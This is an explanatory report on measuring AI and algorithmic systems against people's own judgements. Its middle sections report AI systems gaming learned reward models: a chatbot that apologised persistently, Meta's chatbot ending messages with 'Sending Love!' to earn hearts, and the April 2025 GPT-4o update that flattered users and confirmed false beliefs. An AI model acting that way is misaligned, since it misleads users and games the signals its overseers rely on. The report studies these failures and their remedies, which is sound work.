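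So far, Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic people. He argues that real preference data can't show whether a model is right when it reports that participants care more about one criterion than another. He therefore gave a synthetic population hidden moral types and biases, generated 98 million usable choices from it, and checked whether the model could recover those types and biases. The model passed all 16 checks, although Nowak says that two of them are weaker than their titles suggest.

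This is a useful test of the software, because a model that can't recover known preferences from clean data is unlikely to recover real ones. But the test can't show that real people's preferences have the structure Nowak built into the data. Real participants may get tired, contradict themselves or care about something outside the seven criteria.

The real study will also be much smaller, with several thousand comparisons per group of participants. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that neural choice models need at least 50 observations per weight. One part of AllotNet has 2,353 weights, so that part alone would need about 118,000 observations. He plans to compare the model with a simpler statistical method better suited to small samples.

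Nowak also compared the model's household scores with a standard measure of food consumption in four real surveys. The rank correlations were 0.70 to 0.80 in three surveys and 0.29 in the fourth. He warns that the food measure is one of the inputs to the score, which accounts for some of the agreement. None of these tests compares the model with the judgement of someone who needs aid. Even in the real questionnaire, participants divide aid among other people, so their answers will be third-party labels unless the participants are candidates for the aid.

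### Is a learned model better than an ordinary proxy?

The case for learned models is that their errors are easier to fix. A hospital that predicts spending perfectly will still pass over sick people whose care has cost little. A model that perfectly predicted what those patients say about their own health would have no such gap, so every improvement in prediction would bring it closer to their judgements. Developers can also check a learned model by asking more people, as Microsoft did when it graded its search labellers against searchers' own tags. A learned model can cover far more cases than anyone could survey. For example, a formula trained on villagers' rankings of households can score every household in a country.

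This argument works only if the model learns from the people affected. Most reward models learn from raters, so a model that predicted perfectly would reproduce the raters' choices, including those that the people affected would reject. It would be more accurate to say that such a score measures "choices by paid raters who compared two answers once" than "human preference".

A model also keeps repeating old judgements after people's minds or circumstances have changed. Follett and Henderson cite a study from Burkina Faso that tracked how well two methods identified households with low consumption. A proxy means test did better than community rankings at first. Both became less accurate over time, but the test declined faster, and within a year the rankings were ahead. Retraining can require little new data. Follett and Henderson cut their formula's error rate by about 12 points by combining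 what it had learned two years earlier with new rankings from only five communities.

Models that learn from people's judgements also learn the faults in those judgements. A model trained on the ratings of patients who expect little will predict that they are content with poor care, and a hospital that relied on it would have even less reason to visit them. For questions that patients can't settle, a record of outcomes may be the better label.

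Evaluators should therefore test in each case whether a learned model beats an ordinary proxy, using fresh judgements from the people affected and measuring different groups separately. A reward model that matches 75% of users' choices overall might match 85% for the two-thirds of users who resemble its raters and only 55% for everyone else.

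## What happens when a system is trained to score well on a learned preference model?

Training a system to score well on a learned preference model usually improves its answers at first. With further training, the score keeps rising, but the answers improve more slowly and may eventually get worse. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

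### Why optimisation changes the question

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks ordinary answers, but developers use the model to find or produce answers with unusually high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point better than the mean, because half of the extra score is error. High-scoring answers are therefore worse than their scores indicate, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still gives a better one on average.

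Quality can fall when training leads a system to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn from short answers that longer ones are more informative, which is true up to a page. Training can then push the system to write five pages, where the pattern no longer holds. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) think that failures on unfamiliar answers cause most of the decline they measured.

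*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The system trained with it apologised persistently, and training collapsed. The best-studied feature that reward models favour is length. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers account for much of the measured gain from training on preferences, and that raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text and emojis.

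### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to generate n answers to each question, score them with the reward model, and show the user only the one with the top score. This requires no training, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

Researchers measure how far training moves the system from its original behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained system gives, they divide the answer's probability under the trained system by its probability under the original system and take the natural logarithm of the result. They then average these logarithms.

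For best-of-n, this distance has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the original system's answers that score below a particular answer. That answer wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and it could be any of the $n$ draws. Selection therefore makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With 16 draws, the very best answers become almost 16 times as likely, and an answer of middling score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Among winning answers, the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, so

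$$\text{distance} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The distance depends only on n if no answers tie. It measures how strongly the developer has selected, not whether the selected answers are any better.

### The 2022 curve

Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as this distance grows. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then used a small model to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

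With $d$ as the square root of the distance, the gold score followed the curve

$$\text{true gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly the improvement fades. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The table shows an invented case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers drawn (n) | Distance | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
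| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at $d = 2$, or about 148 answers. It reaches 90% of that maximum with 16 answers and falls back to two-thirds of it with 60,000. The small reward model's own score would rise with every row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop adding answers.

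Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The "true" gain in this experiment is another model's score, and no person judged whether the selected answers were better. The curve therefore shows what happens when a small model imitates a large one. If both models overrated long answers, the experiment would count extra length as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues name this use of a model as ground truth as the main limitation of their work, since it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

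### Forecasting the gain in human ratings

An October 2026 study used real human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tried to forecast how much people's ratings would improve before anyone optimised against a proxy. In the same notation as the 2022 curve, their forecast is

$$\text{gain in human ratings} \approx A d + B d^2.$$

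(Their own paper uses $d$ for the distance itself, not its square root.)

$A$ measures how strongly human ratings rise with the proxy score. It equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between the two, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. $B$ measures how the gain's growth changes as selection gets stronger. Ignoring a correction for lopsided scores, $B$ is negative if items with extreme proxy scores, high or low, get below-average ratings. If $A$ is positive and $B$ is negative, the gain starts to level off.

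Suppose the correlation is 0.5, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and $B$ is −0.3. Then $A$ is about 0.71. At a distance of 0.10, $d$ is 0.32, so the first term adds 0.22 and the second subtracts 0.03, for a forecast gain of about 0.19.

The researchers used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They usually took one person's rating as the proxy and the average of the other people's ratings as the standard. In another test, they used GPT-4o's scores as the proxy. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items. In the other 70%, they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and measured how much the average human rating rose. The table shows the results at a distance of 0.10, in units that differ between rows.

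| Rated items | Proxy | Average gain | Average error, A only | Average error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories | One human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The full forecast was off by 4% to 17% of the gain. Some simpler approaches, such as fitting a curve directly to the first 30% of items, did about as well, so the two coefficients are useful mainly because they are easy to interpret.

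These results apply only to very gentle optimisation. The main tests stopped at a distance of 0.10, but choosing the better of two answers normally gives a distance of 0.19. A negative $B$ suggests that the gain is growing more slowly, but it doesn't show where the gain will peak or whether it will ever fall. The study therefore can't confirm or refute the decline in the 2022 curve.

The main tests by Choi and colleagues also reweighted existing texts instead of asking people to rate new ones. In a separate test, they trained a small language model, and its gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same distance. But that test used a second reward model as the standard instead of human ratings. Even the labels in the main tests were third-party, because the human raters were judging other people's texts.

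### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta trained a chatbot on predictions of its own users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that Meta AI users can attach to a message.

The model's predictions were accurate for versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. Across 10 such versions, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live use.

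The researchers then trained two new versions to score well on this model, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the smaller weight on hearts got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the one with the larger weight got 28% more. So training for predicted hearts did increase actual hearts.

The chatbot's tone also became "more positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The version with the larger weight lost more helpfulness. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the chatbot started ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts to close a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get a heart.

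A 28% increase in hearts therefore doesn't mean that users were 28% more satisfied. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. If that was the baseline rate in the live test, hearts rose from 10 to about 13 per 10,000 messages, which is weak evidence of how people felt about the rest. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are only a practical proxy for satisfaction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

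OpenAI's experience shows that a company can be misled even when it tests a new model with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

One of the changes was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

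Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and the company had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

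By Sunday, 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later described the release as "the wrong call". In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

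OpenAI wrote this account itself, within days of the events, and gave no figures. It calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal rather than the other changes.

### Did the prediction fail, or the standard?

Optimising for predicted approval can go wrong because the preference model mispredicts what people approve of, or because people approve of answers that are bad for them. Showing people the trained system's answers can distinguish these problems. If people dislike the highest-scoring answers, the model mispredicted their approval. If they like those answers but end up misinformed or worse off, approval was the wrong standard.

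The GPT-4o update failed mostly because approval was an inadequate standard. Users in the trial liked the model, as the reward signal would have predicted, but their quick approval was a poor guide to how well it would serve people over days of use. Similarly, users gave high ratings to conversations with Claude that seemed to have left people with false beliefs. Meta's hearts also reflected real approval. The reward model that overrated apologies probably predicted approval incorrectly, since few people want an apology in every answer.

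*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how optimisation can turn a slight bias in people's choices into a large change in a model's behaviour. It defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the paper's analysis, training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

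Suppose a system agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers have twice the average weight of answers that correct the mistake. After training, the system will agree

$$\frac{0.2 \times 2}{0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1} = 33\%$$

of the time. If stronger training makes the average weight four times as large, the figure rises to 50%. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would produce the same result if their choices favoured agreement.

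To see how often agreeing with a user earns a higher reward, the researchers took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

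This experiment doesn't show whether the reward models learned to favour agreement from people's real preferences or by mistake, because nobody asked people to compare the replies. But Shapira and colleagues suggest that someone who believes a falsehood may prefer the reply that repeats it because it looks correct. They therefore conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic if the person who asks a question also rates the answers. If so, first-party labels could increase sycophancy, even though they are better than outsiders' labels for learning what someone feels or was searching for. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture.

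### How well do the remedies work?

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and trust a high score only when the models agree, or use the lowest of their scores. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same ratings tend to overrate the same answers. A review by Oprea and Bâra concludes that ensembles make reward models more robust without removing all the blind spots that a system can exploit.

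A related approach is to build a single reward model that is harder to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested one by having it pick the best of up to 405 answers. Of the three reward models compared, the standard one gave its own choices the highest scores, but a separate judge model rated those choices lowest and the new model's choices highest. This is encouraging, although the judge was again a model rather than a person.

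Developers often reduce a system's reward as it moves further from its original behaviour. In the 2022 experiments, this worked like stopping training early. It kept the system from going as far past the point where answer quality peaked, but it didn't produce better answers at any given distance from the original behaviour. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

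A limit on drift also has to be set at the right level. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the distance the system drifts or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer with more comparisons can therefore allow more drift, but going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments very well, though their "true" scores also came from a model, one with 70 billion parameters.

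Even a small drift in the wrong direction can be harmful. Meta used a drift penalty and still got the affectionate goodbyes. Adding a short line to the end of a message may change little else about a chatbot's behaviour.

The most direct way to correct a reward model is to collect new human labels for the answers it now overrates, retrain it, and resume training the system. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the true gain. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise the gain from about 4.2 to about 7.7. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last.

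Collecting new labels fixes a preference model's bad predictions, because people who are tired of apologies can say so, but it doesn't help when the ratings themselves are a bad standard. If OpenAI had collected more thumbs-up ratings from the users who liked its update, it would have had even more evidence for releasing it. New data from Meta's users would probably have confirmed that they give hearts to affectionate goodbyes.

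OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let its testers' concerns block the release, even if users' ratings are good. The testers were right in April 2025, but one case doesn't show how often such concerns would be false alarms.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example above, a penalty that halved the weight of agreeing answers would bring the system back to agreeing 20% of the time. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained system as little as possible. They haven't tested the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

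The penalty depends on a reliable way to detect agreement, and a system could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy when a user gets a date wrong, but much harder when he says his sister started the argument.

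## How can one evaluation use both proxies and people's judgements?

An evaluator can score every case against a proxy, ask a small random sample of people for their judgements, and use the difference between those judgements and the proxy scores to correct the overall score. The corrected score estimates the result of asking everyone and costs much less to obtain. Its accuracy depends on how well the sample represents the whole group and how well the question captures the judgement being measured.

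### Correcting a proxy with 200 phone calls

Suppose, with invented figures, that a council's chatbot answers 10,000 questions from tenants about repairs. The council counts a question as resolved if the tenant doesn't write again within a week. By this proxy, the chatbot resolved 80% of them, but some of the silent tenants had given up. The council therefore phones 200 tenants, chosen at random, and asks whether the answer solved their problem. The share who say yes is 12 points lower than the proxy's figure for the same tenants. Subtracting 12 points from 80% gives an estimate of 68% for all 10,000 questions.

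This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for averages, medians and several other statistics. For an average, the estimate is

$$\bar f_{\text{all}} - \left(\bar f_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the proxy passes a case, $y$ is 1 if the person does, and a bar means an average. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

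The estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is, because the correction removes the proxy's bias. But the 200 tenants must come from the same population as the 10,000, and the council must choose the proxy without using the 200 tenants' answers. If it tried several waiting periods and kept the one that best matched those answers, the correction would probably be too small.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from one random sample to another, is

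$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } (f-y)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of } f}{N}},$$

with $n = 200$ and $N = 10{,}000$. Suppose the proxy and the tenant disagree in 15% of cases. That is 30 of the 200, with 27 tenants whose problem the proxy wrongly counts as resolved and 3 who wrote again about something else. The variance of $f-y$ is then $0.15 - 0.12^2$, or about 0.136, and the standard error is about 2.6 points. If they disagree in 30% of cases, it rises to about 3.8 points. The 200 answers alone, without any proxy, would give 3.3 points, so the weaker proxy makes the estimate worse. In this example, the proxy stops helping once disagreement passes about 23%.

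To see why, suppose that, by chance, the proxy passes 84% of the 200 tenants instead of 80%, and 72% of them say that the answer solved their problem. The formula subtracts the extra 4 points from 72% to get 68%, on the assumption that luck raised the tenants' judgements by the same amount. That is sensible if the proxy follows their judgements closely. If it barely follows them, the 4 points are weak evidence about those judgements, and subtracting them adds noise.

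Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by subtracting only part of the surplus. They multiply it by a weight,

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{covariance of } y \text{ and } f}{(1 + n/N) \times \text{variance of } f},$$

which is larger when the proxy and the judgements rise and fall together. With 15% disagreement the weight is about 0.74, so the lucky draw's 72% becomes 69%. With 30% disagreement it is about 0.28, and the result is 71%. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points.

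| Method | 15% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 judgements alone | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Full correction | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Tuned correction | 2.5 | 3.2 |

With the better proxy, the 200 calls are worth about 340 calls without one. With the weaker proxy, they are worth about 213, a gain that may not justify the extra work.

Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the tuned version always improves on using the judgements alone, but their proof is for large samples. The council has to estimate the weight from the same few answers, and a badly estimated weight can do more harm than the proxy does good. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this happens. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between proxy and judgements must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. That is 0.07 for 200 judgements but 0.35 for 10. The council's weaker proxy has a correlation of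 about 0.25, so it would help with 200 calls and probably hurt with 10. (Yes-or-no answers have a different threshold, so this is a rough guide.)

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same answers to choose the weight and compute the estimate tends to make the margin of error look too small. The usual remedy is to split the sample in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Splitting the sample raises the required correlation somewhat, to 0.10 for 200 judgements.

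No version of the correction fixes the errors in individual cases. An overall gap of 12 points could be 5 points among most tenants and 40 points among the fifth who are over 70, perhaps because older tenants are more likely to give up. A random sample of 200 tenants would include only about 40 people over 70. If the council suspects such a difference, it should phone more older tenants, report their results separately, and weight the answers when it calculates the overall figure.

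### How many human labels can a model judge save?

The council could have a language model read each conversation and decide whether the answer was right, instead of waiting to see whether tenants write again. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat a language model's verdicts as ground truth or correct them roughly, for example by combining the verdicts from several prompts.

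Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. At best, 200 human labels plus unlimited verdicts from the judge are as good as 400 human labels alone.

Here, the judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the human labels, and the system's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. The two are closely related. On a question with two possible answers, a judge that compares the system's answer with its own gives a wrong verdict exactly when its own answer is wrong.

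Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge flags all 100 wrong answers, its mistakes must all be false alarms, so it flags 200 answers and half of its flags are right. If it flags only 60 of the wrong answers, it has missed 40, so its other 60 mistakes are false alarms, and again half of its flags are right. When a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, no more than half of its flags can be right.

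Flags that are wrong half the time are weak evidence. With unlimited verdicts, the tuned correction makes each human label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. If $p$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $q$ the share that the judge flags, then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\text{share of flags that are right} - p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{share of wrong answers flagged} - q}{1-q}.$$

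The second fraction can't exceed 1. At most half of the flags are right, so the first fraction is at most $(0.5-p)/(1-p)$, which is never more than a half. Each label is therefore worth at most two, assuming that flagged answers are more likely than others to be wrong. In the example, the judge that catches every error has a $\rho^2$ of 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. The algebra covers only the tuned correction with right-or-wrong labels, but the theorem shows that other corrections can't do better.

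Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their experiments than the limit allows. The limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply to the council yet, because tenants reject 32% of the chatbot's answers and the better proxy is wrong about 15%. But if the council improved the chatbot until tenants rejected 10%, the same proxy would make more mistakes than the chatbot, and using it could at most halve the number of calls.

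### Does an algorithm predict something it shouldn't?

When evaluators have several proxies but no direct record of the construct, they can still check whether an algorithm predicts those proxies better than it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. For example, a depression questionnaire should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety. Coston (2026) develops a statistical test for this property in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*.

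The evaluator first uses a set-aside group of cases to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. For each remaining person, she calculates how far each prediction was from what happened and ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst. The algorithm passes if the forbidden outcome ranks worse than chance would explain. The test limits how often a bad algorithm passes by luck but not how often a good one fails, so a failure is inconclusive.

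Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was predicted less well than all three for 46% of students, so the model passed the test for gender. It failed the test for race, recorded as white or non-white, because race was predicted better than all three for 91% of students. A version that Coston had trained to hide race also failed.

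This result is harder to interpret because 93% of the students were white. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93% chance of being white. For each white student, that prediction would be closer to the truth than a 50% chance of above-median grades. Some of the 91% may therefore come from the racial make-up of the data. The original model's ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on how many students are white, does support Coston's concern. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

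The evidence about the version trained to hide race is weaker. Its correlation with race was 0.10, down from 0.39 in the original model and below its correlations with all three measures of success. Coston attributes the failure to information about race that remains in the scores and emerges when they are converted into probabilities. The lopsided data could also explain it.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The test couldn't establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25 or whether a defendant is Black, though the comparison with race only narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0255, against a required 0.025). Even a clear pass would not have shown whether re-arrest is a good proxy for crime.

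People's judgements can serve as one of the acceptable outcomes. If the council had a model to choose which tenants need a follow-up call, it could test whether the model predicts "the tenant says the problem remains" better than "the tenant is over 70".

### When a question has two defensible answers

The phone survey treats each tenant's yes or no as the truth, but a tenant whose heating works again after three confusing messages could reasonably give either answer. If 10% of tenants are in this position and half of them said yes, the estimate of 68% could have been anywhere from 63% to 73% depending on how the caller worded the question, and the standard error doesn't include this variation.

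*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions indeterminate. A single person can find both answers reasonable, which is different from annotators disagreeing with each other. Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is toxic, 20% think it is fine, and 40% think either label is defensible. If raters must choose one label and the last group splits evenly, 60% say "toxic". If everyone in that group picks "fine", only 40% say "toxic". A website that removes comments when most raters call them toxic would remove this one in the first case and keep it in the second, although the raters' opinions are the same.

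This can lead an evaluator to the wrong automated judge. Suppose 60 of 100 comments have one clear label and 40 could go either way, and that human raters call all 40 toxic when they have to choose. Judge A labels every clear comment correctly but calls the other 40 non-toxic. Judge B calls the 40 toxic but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong. The evaluator picks B because it agrees with the raters on 80 comments and A on only 60, even though B gave 20 unreasonable labels and A gave none.

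Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy. That figure comes from one task and only these models, so the typical gap could be quite different. They point out that the problem also affects prediction-powered inference, which relies on the same kind of human labels.

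Evaluators can reduce the problem by letting people choose every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it. The council could then report the share of clear yeses and the share of maybes separately.

### When people's reports are the biased measure

Prediction-powered inference uses people's answers to correct the proxy, while measurement calibration uses the proxy to correct people's answers. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies the second method to records of disaster losses, which depend partly on how well each county collects them. The proxy is sensor readings, which are less complete than the records but aren't distorted when a county office is short-staffed.

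The method uses a model of the form

$$\text{reported outcome} = \text{true outcome} + \alpha A,$$

where $A$ is 1 if a report is biased and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bias. A neural network first uses the proxies to estimate the underlying conditions in each place. A second network looks for systematic differences in the reports that those conditions don't explain, and sorts places into two groups. The researchers then match each place in one group with places in the other that have similar conditions, and the average difference between their reports is the estimate of $\alpha$. If one group of counties reports losses of $5 million and counties with the same storms report $8 million, $\alpha$ is −$3 million.

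The sorting alone can't show which group's reports are wrong. The analyst also needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that understaffed offices miss losses rather than invent them. More importantly, the proxies must capture everything relevant about the true outcome. In the knee study, an analyst who used the standard X-ray grade as the unbiased proxy would have attributed Black patients' extra pain to how they reported it, even though the X-rays contained signs of the pain that the grade had missed.

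The method is therefore safer when the evaluator knows how the bias arises. It also suits reports of health better than reports of satisfaction, because a medical examination can check what people say about their health, but no instrument can check how satisfied they say they are.

### Designing the survey

Anyone who combines a proxy with people's judgements should report whom they asked, about what, when, what those people knew, and what happened to those who didn't answer. Each of these could change the council's 68%.

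The council sampled people who had used the chatbot. Tenants who can't use it, or who looked at it and phoned the office instead, had no chance of selection, so the 68% doesn't cover them. If the council had drawn questions at random instead of tenants, someone who wrote five times would have had five chances of a call, and people with stubborn problems write more often. Either choice can be reasonable, but the proxy must count the same unit as the survey, whether that is tenants or questions.

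When a chatbot deals with repairs, evaluators can ask tenants about different things. "Did the answer solve your problem?" is about the outcome of using the chatbot. "Is your heating working?" is about the tenant's condition, which might have improved because a neighbour fixed the boiler. "Should a chatbot deal with repairs?" is about the procedure. None of the tenants' answers would establish whether the boiler is safe, which an engineer would have to check.

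The result also needs a comparison. Liu and colleagues describe a "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an organisation would do without the predictive system. For the council, this is probably its old phone line. The chatbot's 68% would be disappointing if the phone line had solved 75% of similar problems, but a clear improvement if it had solved 50%.

If the council calls an hour after the chat, tenants will know whether the answer was clear but not whether it worked. After two months, many will have forgotten which message helped. Two weeks is a reasonable compromise, since by then the proxy's one-week window has closed and most simple repairs should have been done. The council should set the date in advance, so that nobody can pick whichever date gives the best result.

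A tenant may be content to wait ten days for heating because she doesn't know that the council has promised to restore it within three. The council could tell a random half of the sample about the promise before asking the question. If fewer of the informed tenants say yes, some of the others' approval probably depended on not knowing. With 100 tenants in each half, the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points or more to stand out from chance, so detecting a smaller one would require a larger sample.

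Non-response is the most serious threat because it can undo the random selection that the correction depends on. Tenants who gave up on the chatbot may also ignore the council's calls. Vishnubhatla and colleagues cite research in which New York residents' readiness to report floods varied systematically with the social and economic make-up of their neighbourhoods.

Suppose the council had to select 250 tenants to get its 200 answers, and 136 (68%) said yes. The true figure for all 250 could be anywhere from 54%, if the 50 who didn't answer would all have said no, to 74%, if they would all have said yes. This range is wider than the random error from a sample of 200.

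The council has the proxy for all 250, so it can check whether the missing tenants' questions were resolved as often as the others'. A similar rate would be mildly reassuring, but the correction depends on the gap between the proxy and the judgement, which the council can't measure for tenants who didn't answer. If their gap were 24 points instead of 12, the estimate would fall from 68% to about 66%. Visiting a random 15 of these 50 tenants at home would give the council some idea of which figure to believe.
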